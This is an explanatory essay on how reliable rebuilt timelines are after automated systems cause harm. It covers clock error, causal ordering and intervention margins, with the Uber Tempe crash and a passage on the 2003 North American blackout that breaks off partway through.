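# How reliable are timelines rebuilt after automated systems act?

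## What a rebuilt timeline is, and how it shows whether a person could have intervened

When an automated system such as a car, a power grid, an accounting program or a group of AI agents causes harm, investigators usually start after the events are over. They collect the system's logs, which are the records it writes of its own events as it runs, along with any recordings and witness testimony. From these they infer which events happened, when, and in what order. The resulting account is called a reconstruction. Engineers use it to find the fault, and courts and regulators use it to decide who should answer for the harm. Auditors often use it more narrowly, to determine whether anyone had time to prevent the harm.

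In principle, a person could have intervened if there was enough time to act between the moment they could first have known that something was wrong and the moment after which nothing could help. Most of the difficulty is in establishing those two times. They often come from different machines with different clocks, and a recorded time may not mark the event a reader assumes it does. A correction of a few seconds can be enough to change the conclusion from finding that nobody could have helped to finding that somebody should have.

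### Events, records and inferences

Digital forensics, the examination of computers and their data as evidence, has terms for the steps between what happened and what an investigator concludes. In the survey paper *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Breitinger, Studiawan and Hargreaves (2025) start with an event E that happened over some interval of time. The event left changes on one or more machines, such as new log lines or altered file dates. An examiner later extracts these changes as timeline entries, each with a time, the source of that time, and a context that gives the meaning of the time. From the entries, the examiner infers an event E′, a scenario that may have occurred.

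The reconstructed events can differ from the actual ones. Several scenarios may fit the same entries equally well, though at most one is what happened. The examiner has to test them against the evidence, for which forensic scientists have formal methods, and may still be left with more than one. Breitinger and colleagues also object to calling a timeline entry an event, even a small one. The date in a file's "modified" field reflects how that file system behaves, and an examiner has to understand that behaviour before concluding that somebody modified the file.

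Missing entries are even harder to interpret. After the event but before anyone preserves the data, systems delete old logs to make room for new ones, machines reboot, and programs overwrite their own traces each time they run. A crash can destroy the entries for the minutes that matter, and some systems never had the relevant logging switched on. So if a timeline shows no warning, there may have been none, or its record may have been lost or never made.

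The *Guide to Computer Security Log Management*, published in 2006 by the US standards institute NIST, reproduces a line from a web server's log that illustrates the difference between an event, a record and an inference. The line, written in October 2005, gives the address of the machine that sent a request, a time, the text of the request, a status code and the size of the response. The request contains commands to fetch a file called "nikons" from another machine, make it executable and run it. The event is whatever passed between those machines that morning, and the record is this one line. That the server ran the file is an inference the line alone does not support, and the guide describes the attack only as an attempt.

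### What a timestamp marks

A timestamp is the time a log attaches to an event, read from one particular clock. According to NIST, the timestamp 05:41:18 on the line about "nikons" marks when the server finished handling the request, not when the request arrived, as a reader would naturally assume. The request arrived earlier, but the line doesn't show how much earlier. That interval is probably trivial for a web page, but for a job that runs for half a minute, it could be all the time in which a person might have acted.

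*SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of how intrusion detectors reason about time, distinguishes event time from observation time, which logs often conflate. Event time is when the action happened according to the sensor's clock, and observation time is when the record reaches the system that collects it. A record can arrive late and still carry the right event time, so an investigator can recover the correct order by sorting by event time instead of arrival time. The problem is worse when a program timestamps each entry as it writes it. An overloaded machine may write the entry late, and sorting can't correct for that delay because the timestamp includes it.

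Time resolution, the smallest step a log can express, also matters. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) starts from the everyday idea that something happened at 3:15 if it happened after the clock read 3:15 and before it read 3:16. If a log records only minutes, two entries marked 14:03 may have come in either order, and an entry marked 14:03 may have come an instant or nearly two minutes before one marked 14:04.

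Clocks can also be wrong. A clock offset is the difference between the time a clock shows and a reference time. In an example from NIST, the timestamps put event A 45 seconds before event B, when A really happened two minutes after B. The two clocks must disagree by 165 seconds to produce this error, yet no entry would look odd by itself.

Offsets also change, because no two clocks run at exactly the same rate. Lamport put the rate error of a typical crystal clock at about one part in a million, or less than a tenth of a second a day. At that rate, a clock would take about four months to drift by ten seconds. Real machines have done worse. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study in which only about 74% of some 8,000 web servers were within 10 seconds of a reference clock. That figure is too old to apply to a particular machine today, but it is a fair reason to measure a clock's offset before relying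 on it. Time zone mistakes are probably easier to spot, because they shift entries by whole hours.

A constant clock offset does no harm if every event of interest was recorded by the same clock, because shifting all the entries by three minutes changes neither their order nor the gaps between them. The offset becomes a problem when an investigator merges logs from two machines into one list.

### Putting events in order

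Two events have a causal order when one had to happen for the other to happen. Clock errors can't change this order. For example, a letter arrives after someone posts it, even if its postmarks show the opposite.

The standard formal treatment is Lamport's relation "happened before", which he defined for a distributed system, meaning a set of separate processes (running programs, for most purposes) that communicate by sending messages. Writing a → b for "a happened before b", Lamport gave three conditions:

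1. When one process goes through a and later through b, a → b.
2. When a process sends a message (event a) and another process receives it (event b), a → b.
3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

The third condition lets an investigator link events into a chain. Suppose a monitoring program logs a fault and then sends an alert, and an operator's console receives the alert and then displays it. The fault came before the display, even if the console's clock was an hour slow.

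If neither a → b nor b → a, the two events are concurrent, meaning that no chain of messages and same-process steps connects them. Concurrent events need not be simultaneous, and one may have happened well before the other by a perfect clock. The relation is a partial order because it leaves some pairs of events unordered. Lamport later wrote that he had recognised the idea from special relativity, in which observers can disagree about which of two events came first unless one could have affected the other.

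The relation is a little broader than ordinary causation. Lamport explains a → b as meaning that a could affect b, and the first condition orders any two steps of one program, whether or not they are related. This isn't a problem when putting events in order, but it matters when assigning blame, because a chain from one event to another shows that the first could have influenced the second, but not that it did.

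Lamport also observed that one process has no information about what another has done until a message about it arrives. The same is true of people. If a fault occurs at 14:00 and the first alarm reaches the operator at 14:03, the operator's chance to act begins at 14:03, even if the logs make the fault obvious a month later.

Printed timelines tend to hide all this, because a list puts every pair of entries in order even when the evidence doesn't establish one. Lamport showed how a system can number its events consistently with the partial order. Each process keeps a counter, raises it between events, and attaches it to every message. On receiving a message, a process moves its own counter past the attached number. If a → b, then a gets the lower number, but a lower number doesn't show that one event happened before another in the partial order. Turning the numbers into a full list also takes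 an arbitrary rule for ties. Different choices give different lists, all consistent with what happened, because the events themselves determine only the partial order.

Events can also be linked outside the machines. In an example from Lamport, a person issues a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who issues a second request on a different computer. The second request may well get the earlier timestamp, and no procedure that uses only the computers' own events can guarantee the right order, because the telephone call is in neither log. An investigator can still learn of the call from the two friends or the phone company's records.

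A recorded causal link between two events establishes their order. Without one, the order of events on different clocks has to be worked out from their timestamps. Suppose clock A is right to within *e*A seconds, clock B to within *e*B, and the timestamps of two events lie *g* seconds apart. The true gap is then between *g* − (*e*A + *e*B) and *g* + (*e*A + *e*B). If *g* is larger than *e*A + *e*B, the whole range is positive and the order is certain. Otherwise, the events could have happened in either order. For example, if two clocks are each accurate to within ten seconds, a fifteen-second gap between timestamps isn't enough to establish the order. Heinzl and Nissl state the rule in this form, and they count the rounding of timestamps as part of each clock's error.

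### From order to margin

To find out whether a person could have intervened, an investigator needs more than an order. The cue is the first sign from which a person could have known that action was needed. The irreversible step is the event after which the harm could no longer be prevented or undone. The time between them is the intervention window. Against it stands the time needed, which is the time a person takes to notice, decide and act, plus the time the action takes to work (brakes do not stop a car at once). The margin is what is left over:

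margin = (time of irreversible step − time of cue) − time needed

If the margin is negative, a person could not have intervened in time.

Nuclear engineers do nearly the same calculation before any accident happens. In 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, published guidelines for judging whether operators could respond to a fire in time. The time window runs from the start of the event until the action no longer helps, typically because irreversible damage has occurred. Analysts subtract the delay before the operators acknowledge the cue, then compare the remainder with the time the operators need to detect the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do, walk to the equipment, collect tools and put on protective gear. If there is no cue, the analyst must assume that nobody responds. The formula above starts slightly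 earlier, when the sign appears, and counts noticing it as part of the time needed. Either method works as long as the time spent noticing is not counted twice.

The guidelines express the margin as a percentage of the time needed, which makes some sense. Twelve spare seconds is a 40% margin on a thirty-second task but only 4% on a five-minute task, where a single wrong turn in a corridor would use it up.

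Whether a person had time to intervene can depend on whether two clocks agree, as an invented example shows. A bank's monitoring system displays a warning about a payment at 14:03:10 on clock A. The payment leaves the bank at 14:03:52 on clock B, which is on another machine, and nobody can recall the payment after that. A clerk needs 30 seconds to notice the warning, decide and block the payment, including the time the block takes to work. If the clocks agree, the window is 42 seconds and the margin is +12 seconds, so the clerk had time.

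Now suppose that clock B was running 20 seconds fast. The payment really left at 14:03:32, so the window shrinks to 22 seconds and the margin is −8 seconds, which means the clerk could not have intervened in time.

Suppose instead that investigators know each clock only to within ten seconds either way. If clock A was ten seconds slow and clock B ten seconds fast, the window was 22 seconds. If the errors ran the opposite way, it was 62 seconds. The margin therefore lies between −8 and +32 seconds. Investigators can still be sure of the order of the two events, because the recorded gap of 42 seconds exceeds the combined error of 20, but the recorded margin of 12 seconds is too small to establish that the true margin was positive. A timeline can therefore have every event in the right order and still be too imprecise to show whether anyone could have intervened.

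A causal link between the two logs can sometimes settle whether there was time to intervene. Suppose the monitoring machine also sent the payment machine a routine message, logged as sent at 14:03:20 on clock A and received at 14:03:15 on clock B. A message can't arrive before it is sent, so clock B must have been at least five seconds behind clock A. By clock A, then, the payment left at 14:03:57 or later, the window was at least 47 seconds and the margin was at least +17 seconds, so there was time. A message in the other direction could show that there wasn't. If the payment machine had logged sending a message at 14:03:40 and the monitoring machine had logged receiving it at 14:03:25, clock B would have been at least 15 seconds ahead, and the margin could have been no better than −3 seconds.

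So far the 30 seconds has been treated as a fact, but response time is often the least certain number in the calculation. People differ, so the NRC guidelines tell analysts to collect a range of response times, especially when the time needed is close to the time available. In their example, the fastest crews align a valve in 15 to 20 minutes, but records for 65 crews show that all of them finished within 35 minutes, so the analyst should use 35. A rough upper estimate is enough when hours are available, such as when a cue comes 90 minutes into a six-hour window and four and a half hours remain.

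Planners use the slow figure because it keeps them from relying on a response that may come too late. After an accident, it is less clear which figure is the cautious one. Suppose a crew had 25 minutes to align that valve and failed. If the investigator uses the slowest crews' time of 35 minutes, the margin is −10 minutes, and no one is at fault for running out of time. If the investigator uses the fastest crews' time of 15 minutes, the margin is +10 minutes. An investigator who reports only one of these margins has decided what to expect of people, and readers may not realize that a decision was made.

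A positive margin does not establish that a person would have succeeded, either. Under the NRC guidelines, an action is infeasible, regardless of the time available, if fire blocks the way to the equipment or has already broken it. Similarly, our clerk might have had 32 seconds to spare but no authority to block a payment.

### Why the answer changes

A revision is a change to a reconstruction that someone has already stated. It can come from new evidence, corrected times, or a new reading of the same evidence, and the reconstruction in the payment example can be revised for all three reasons.

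Suppose a second log shows that the clerk's screen displayed an earlier warning at 14:02:40. If the clocks agree, the window grows to 72 seconds and the margin from +12 to +42. Heinzl and Nissl point out that a late record that only adds true facts can't overturn a positive finding, but it can overturn a claim that depends on something being absent, complete, counted or greatest. The second log therefore leaves "A warning appeared at 14:03:10" true but makes "The first warning appeared at 14:03:10" false. Because the cue is by definition the first sign, every statement of an intervention window depends on a claim that a late record can overturn. As long as the time of the irreversible step doesn't change, finding an earlier sign can only lengthen the window, which makes it look more likely that someone could have acted.

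Correcting a clock error changes the times of recorded events without adding new ones. If clock B is 20 seconds fast, an event it recorded at +12 seconds moves to −8 seconds. If the gap between two events is smaller than the correction, their order may reverse. A tamper-evident log, which makes later changes to its entries detectable, does not protect against this kind of error, because the clock was already wrong when the machine wrote the entry.

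The last kind of revision comes from reinterpreting the existing entries, without newly found records or new measurements. Suppose an engineer explains that the payment machine, like the web server of 2005, stamps a job when it finishes, that this job took 15 seconds, and that the money could not be recalled once the job began. The irreversible step moves back to 14:03:37, and the margin falls from +12 seconds to −3, although the two log lines are the same. Someone might also argue that the first warning was too vague for any clerk to act on, which would move the cue later, or that the bank could have recalled the payment for another hour. Two investigators can agree on every entry and every clock and still disagree about these points, because they depend on what an entry meant and what a person could reasonably have understood from it at the time.

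## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018: from unavoidable to avoidable

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over if the system failed. She turned the steering wheel a fiftieth of a second before the impact and braked after it.

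By the end of June 2018, Tempe police had given opposite answers on whether the car's safety driver could have prevented the death. The recorded times changed little between the first federal account and the last. The answers differed mainly because people used different cues to mark the start of the time she had to react, and one of those cues came from a video that made the road look darker than it was.

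### From the police chief's remarks to the prosecutor's letter

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the collision would have been difficult to avoid whether a computer or a person was driving, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows into the road. Moir had watched the car's video. In the footage her department released two days later, the road is dark and Herzberg appears very late. Anyone who assumed a driver would have seen only what the camera recorded had good reason to agree with Moir.

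The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its first findings on 24 May. According to its *Preliminary Report*, the car's sensors registered Herzberg about 6 seconds before impact, and 1.3 seconds before impact the software determined that the car needed to brake hard. Uber told investigators that it kept emergency braking disabled under computer control to avoid erratic driving and relied on the driver to intervene. The system was not designed to alert the driver, which the local radio station KJZZ put in the headline of its story (*Preliminary Report*, 2018). The NTSB had not yet established a probable cause (Fortune, 2018).

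The car had detected something six seconds before the crash, but nobody had yet shown when Vasquez could have noticed it, so she may have had less time to react.

In June, the Tempe police reversed their chief's first assessment. Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019) reports that they called the crash "entirely avoidable" and said Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone until about the time of the crash. The streaming alone could not show that the crash was avoidable, because even an attentive driver might have been unable to stop in time. Showing that it was avoidable also required evidence of how early an attentive driver would have seen Herzberg.

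Prosecutors raised the same issue in March 2019. The case had gone to Sheila Polk, the attorney for Yavapai County, because the local county attorney's office had worked with Uber. Polk found no basis for charging the company, and Jones Day (2019), a law firm, noted that she gave no further explanation. She wanted more evidence on Vasquez. The collision video, she wrote, "likely does not accurately depict the events that occurred" (quoted in Phoenix New Times). She recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen" and when, as Smart Cities Dive reported. Both depend on light and sightlines, but what the driver should have seen also depends on where her job required her to look, so the two can give different times.

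### The last six seconds

The fullest reconstruction is the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, which the agency's board adopted in November 2019. To follow its timeline, readers need to know how Uber's software predicted where objects would go.

The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted a path from the object's earlier positions and likely goal. The usual goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to travel along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions and started again.

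| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Standing still; not in the way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still; not in the way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and travelling along the left lane |
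| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still; not in the way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible; suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; software plans a gradual slowdown; alert sounds |
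| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez takes the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | – | Vasquez brakes |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it could not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path by tracking her continuously as a pedestrian, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded the sideways movement that would have shown where she was going. The car therefore tracked her for more than four seconds without predicting that she would walk in front of it.

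Uber had deliberately built in the second of inaction that followed, because it saw a risk that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or a change in braking more abrupt than a set limit. When the software recognised one, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. If the danger remained after that second, the car braked up to its limit, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, as in Herzberg's case, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently.

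The speeds in the table fall because the car was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, not braking for Herzberg. The software had planned that slowdown 3.6 seconds before impact. Because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not determine whether the slowdown planned 0.2 seconds before impact had begun by the time Vasquez took the wheel.

### What changed from the preliminary report

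The first detection moved from "about 6" seconds before impact to 5.6, probably because of rounding and a closer look at the sensors. The NTSB first described the radar and lidar observations together, but its final timeline separates them, with radar detecting Herzberg at 5.6 seconds and lidar at 5.2. This separation may also explain why the first classification changed. In May, the agency listed the labels as unknown object, vehicle, then bicycle, the order in which they first appear in the lidar entries alone. The final sequence starts with the radar's "vehicle" and includes the repeated switches between labels.

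Neither NTSB report explains why the time at which the system recognised the emergency moved from 1.3 seconds before impact to 1.2. In the final timeline, the plan to steer around Herzberg starts at 1.5 seconds, stays valid for two more data points and fails at 1.2, so the data points seem to be a tenth of a second apart. The two figures would then differ by a single data point. Investigators may have realigned the data with the moment of impact, or chosen a slightly different event to mark the emergency. At 43 mph the car covered about six feet in a tenth of a second, which is too little to affect the answer about Vasquez. The reports also don't explain why the definition of emergency braking changed from a deceleration above 6.5 metres per second squared to one above 7.

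The agency's account of how the car worked changed in two ways. In May, it had repeated Uber's statement that the car did not perform emergency braking under computer control. By November, its investigators had found that the software could brake at up to 0.71 g after suppressing braking for one second, as long as this would avoid the crash. They had also found that suppression began silently but an alert sounded a second later. The earlier statement that the system was not designed to alert the driver was therefore right only about the moment when the software recognised the emergency.

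The remaining revisions came from new evidence about the road and the driver. In May, the agency said the streetlights did not directly light the place where Herzberg crossed. Its investigators later concluded that the lights would have lit her path well enough for a driver to see her move. The preliminary report also included Vasquez's statements that she had been monitoring the system's display and had not used either of her phones before the crash. Other records later contradicted her statement about the phones and cast doubt on the one about the display.

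### What each record could establish

The times in the table come from the car's own data. For the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical supplement to the final report, Uber supplied a summary of the data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor information, from which they built the timeline. The most important record therefore came from the company under investigation. The NTSB had one independent check on it, from Volvo's factory-fitted modules, which had also recorded the last seconds. Their data on the car's motion agreed with Uber's, but they did not record how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so they could not confirm the classifications.

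The forward-facing video showed Herzberg's position and clothing, that the bicycle had no side reflectors, and that she looked towards the car about a second before it hit her. The video was much less reliable on how early she was visible. She appears in it only about 2 seconds before impact, starting with her shoes. The NTSB warned that the recording was unlikely to show exactly what the driver might have seen, given the camera's resolution and quality. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see considerably more than the video showed.

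Four days after the crash, the Tempe police had tested visibility at the same hour and under the same lighting. One officer stood along Herzberg's likely path in dark clothes, holding a bicycle, while another drove the test car towards the site at 5 mph. The driver reported seeing the officer with the bicycle from 637 feet before the point of impact. The officer was easier to spot than Herzberg would have been, because the driver was moving slowly and knew someone would be there. The test also did not reproduce the positions of the car and Herzberg in the crash. The result is good evidence that darkness did not hide Herzberg, but it doesn't show when an ordinary driver would have noticed her.

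A second camera faced Vasquez. The NTSB calculated from its video that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the almost three minutes before the crash, she looked there 23 times. The last glance began about 6 seconds before impact and ended about 1 second before it. According to Fortune (2019), the police had estimated that she looked back up only half a second before impact, but in either case she had far too little time to stop.

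The camera did not show what she was looking at, because she had placed her phone out of its view. Police obtained records from streaming companies showing that her account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. These records alone do not establish that she was watching the show at any particular second. That inference also depends on the direction of her gaze.

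Vasquez said instead that she had been monitoring the system's tablet, which was mounted above the place where she kept looking. The tablet's data showed no interaction during the last 19 minutes of the trip and nothing that required her attention. Looking at a screen leaves no entry in the data, so the lack of taps alone could not prove that she wasn't monitoring it. The camera footage of where she looked is stronger evidence on this point.

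Investigators measured all the most important times back from the impact, so they didn't have to rely on the time of day shown by each device. A car's clock and a camera's clock may disagree by minutes, but investigators can line up the recordings if they can identify the impact in both. The phone records, however, give the time of day. The show stopped at 9:59, about a minute after the crash, so an error of a few minutes could have placed its end before the impact.

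### Counting from different cues

To calculate Vasquez's margin, we need a cue and an irreversible step. The impact was the irreversible step, but the cue was harder to choose.

The NTSB considered two moments when an attentive driver might have noticed Herzberg. From 5.6 seconds before impact, a driver had a clear line of sight to her. But the car was at the end of a curve, about to emerge from under an overpass, and the agency cited research showing that drivers on a curve do not usually scan beyond their own lane. At 3.9 seconds, the car entered the straight part of the road, 243 feet from the point of impact, just as Herzberg stepped into the next lane. She was now where an attentive driver would normally look.

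The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin a response that prevented the crash. Based on police braking tests, the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g and stop from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds. The NTSB allowed the driver 3.5 seconds from the first detection or 1.9 seconds from the start of the straight, apparently by subtracting the stopping time from the time left before impact, allowing for rounding.

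This calculation is cautious because a braking car takes longer to reach the same place. At 0.92 g, a car travelling at 44 mph stops in about 70 feet. Based on the recorded speeds, the test car was about that far from Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact. If the brakes reached full force instantly, a driver who braked fully by then would have stopped in time. So the driver had all but about the last 1.2 seconds of the window to notice, decide and press the pedal.

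How long that takes varies between people and situations. The table below uses 1.5 and 2.5 seconds only as examples and adds the 1.2 seconds for braking to each.

| Cue | Intervention window (seconds) | Margin with a 1.5-second response | Margin with a 2.5-second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detection by radar; clear line of sight | 5.6 | +2.9 | +1.9 |
| Car enters the straight | 3.9 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
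| Herzberg appears in the video | about 2 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| Software recognises the emergency | 1.2 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Alert sounds | 0.2 | −2.5 | −3.5 |

A driver who was watching the road could have stopped if we count from either of the first two cues, but not if we count from Herzberg's appearance in the video, as Moir in effect did. Counting from the alert also leaves too little time, since the car was about 12 feet from her when it sounded. All these margins come from the same final timeline, so the change from unavoidable to avoidable did not require correcting any recorded time.

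The margins are for a complete stop, which may be more than was necessary. Herzberg was crossing from left to right, and the damage to the car was slightly towards its right-hand side, so she might have got clear if the car had arrived slightly later. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movement to see what the SUV's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, would have done. The system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the variations, this would have slowed the car enough for her to move past, and in the other three the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked ideally, and it had an interest in showing that its system worked. Still, the results suggest that a driver could have responded somewhat later than the table allows and saved Herzberg's life.

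A safety driver, however, may have reason to wait. The car is supposed to avoid pedestrians by itself, so seeing one isn't necessarily a sign that the driver needs to act. According to the NTSB, Uber expected its drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent. An attentive driver who saw Herzberg 3.9 seconds before impact might therefore have waited to see whether the car would respond. On top of a 2.5-second response, a wait of more than 0.2 seconds would have made it too late to stop. The agency made no separate allowance for such a wait in its estimate of 2 to 4 seconds. But Uber also required its drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, which should have shortened their response.

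The NTSB was more cautious than the police, who had called the crash "entirely avoidable". It concluded that an attentive driver "would likely have had sufficient time" to avoid the crash or reduce the force of the impact. That seems about right, because there is strong evidence that Vasquez had a real chance to reduce the harm, but weaker evidence that any attentive safety driver would have stopped the car completely.

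### The driver's inattention and the company's design

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Uber had banned drivers from using phones, trained her to look for people crossing outside crosswalks, and made her responsible for intervening in emergencies. She had also completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. If a driver in that position must keep watching the road, it is reasonable to count her reaction time from when Herzberg came into view.

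The case against the company begins with automation complacency, the tendency of operators to watch an automated system less carefully the better it works. The NTSB listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all of them to an inadequate safety culture. It also named Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

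Several of Uber's decisions made Vasquez's attention more critical. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, while other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019). It rarely reviewed footage from the cameras pointed at its drivers, although it had caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule in under a year of occasional checks. It also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Uber and Volvo both considered the two companies' systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulation, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, giving 12 times the notice Vasquez got. A driver who needed 1.5 seconds to respond would still have started braking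 about 0.2 seconds too late to stop completely before impact.

Uber's decision to have the software delay its response by one second is perhaps the hardest to assess. Without the delay, the alert could have sounded 1.2 seconds before impact instead of 0.2, which would still have been too late for a person to avoid the crash. Based on the recorded speeds, automatic braking from that moment would have needed roughly 0.86 g to stop the car in time. The car could brake that hard, but Uber's software limited braking to 0.71 g. Braking immediately at that limit would still have reduced the impact speed. The agency concluded that the decision not to brake when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

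After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere. Uber then ran data from the crash through the new version and reported that this version would have recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber ran this simulation itself, after its engineers knew exactly what the software had to detect. The result still suggests that the sensors had gathered enough information for a better program to act on.

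Vasquez and Uber can both be responsible, but blaming each means counting the time available from a different cue. For Vasquez, the count starts when an attentive driver could have seen Herzberg. For Uber, it starts at the system's warning, 0.2 seconds before impact, because the company should have expected some drivers to be inattentive. The NTSB's choice of probable cause did not settle who should answer for the death, since the agency does not decide legal fault and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

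A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided when a person in her seat should have seen Herzberg, or how much time she would then have had to react.

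## The 2003 North American blackout: putting thousands of automatic trips in order

Shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003, power failed in an area of about 50 million people, and by 4:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down. The records were spread across control rooms, substations and power plants in eight US states and Ontario. In Tempe, by contrast, one car recorded nearly every event that mattered, and investigators could count back from a single impact.

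The US and Canadian governments set up a joint investigation the next day. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force published its *Interim Report* (2003) in November and its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) the following April. The investigators traced the start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. About an hour passed between the loss of its first major line and the trip that set off the cascade. That was much longer than the seconds Vasquez had, but the alarms in FirstEnergy's control room had stopped working, and for most of that hour the operators didn't know it.

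### How relays spread a failure

Power divides among all the paths open to it. When one transmission line disconnects, the remaining lines pick up its load at once, whether or not they can safely carry it.

Relays are the devices that disconnect lines automatically. The most common kind measures the voltage *V* and current *I* at one end of a line and calculates the apparent impedance:

*Z* = *V* / *I*

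When a line touches a tree, current flows to the ground. The current rises and the voltage drops, so *Z* falls. If *Z* stays below a set value for a set time, the relay opens circuit breakers and the line "trips", or disconnects. Many breakers then reconnect the line within half a second, because most faults are brief. If the fault persists, the line "locks out" and stays disconnected.

Each relay has three settings, or zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and acts without delay. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond, and acts after a short delay. Zone 3 is a backup in case other equipment fails to clear a distant fault. It reaches well past the far end of the line and usually waits one or two seconds before acting.

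An overloaded line on a weakened grid also has a high current and a low voltage. A zone 3 relay can't distinguish this from a distant short circuit, so it may disconnect a line that has no fault. The power then moves to other lines, whose relays may disconnect them too. According to the Task Force, relays disconnected thirteen important lines this way in under five minutes. On some of these lines, in Michigan, engineers had set zone 2 relays to reach as far as zone 3 relays, with no deliberate delay.

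A relay can clear a fault in less than a tenth of a second, while an operator has to notice a change, work out its cause and often telephone someone. People could in principle have kept up with the early failures, when FirstEnergy lost three major lines over 36 minutes, but thousands of events occurred between 16:10:36 and 16:13.

### An hour without alarms

The table uses Eastern Daylight Time. American Electric Power (AEP) was the neighbouring utility, and PJM oversaw the reliability of AEP's grid.

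| Time | On the grid or in the computers | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls after its last valid alarm | No warning that alarms have stopped |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, trips and reconnects | No alarm; AEP telephones about it at 14:32 |
| 14:41 and 14:54 | The main alarm server fails, then its backup | Computer staff receive automatic pages but do not tell the operators |
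| 15:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin locks out | No alarm |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper locks out | Power plants and other control rooms call from about 15:35 |
| 15:41:35 | Star–South Canton locks out | At 15:42 an operator tells the computer staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 15:45 | Smaller lines are failing | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 15:56 | Sammis–Star is overloaded | PJM telephones; FirstEnergy cannot confirm the overload |
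| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star trips | The cascade begins |

The first three major lines failed because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall beneath them. One of them, Harding–Chamberlin, was carrying only 44% of its rated load when it failed. Sammis–Star tripped without touching anything, because the earlier line failures had overloaded it and lowered the voltage enough to trigger its zone 3 relay.

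The alarm program had stalled while processing an event. When the main server failed, the stalled program moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and saw its processes running, but alarms still weren't appearing, and the staff didn't ask the operators about them.

FirstEnergy's system did not warn operators that its alarms had failed, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. When AEP called again at 15:19 about the Star–South Canton trip, the FirstEnergy operator said he had received no alarms and saw no problem.

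### Merging the records

The investigators had recordings of power flows, relay data, computer logs, telephone calls and handwritten notes. Their corrections to the telephone times show how far apart the clocks could be. They moved one AEP recording from 13:32 to 14:32, which looks like a time-zone correction. They moved two recordings from the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw reliability in FirstEnergy's area, by 53 minutes, from 14:43 to 15:36 and from 14:55 to 15:48. That shift would fit a recorder set an hour behind and running seven minutes fast. Correcting only for the time zone would have placed MISO's warning call after the loss of the Star–South Canton line, although the call came about five minutes before it.

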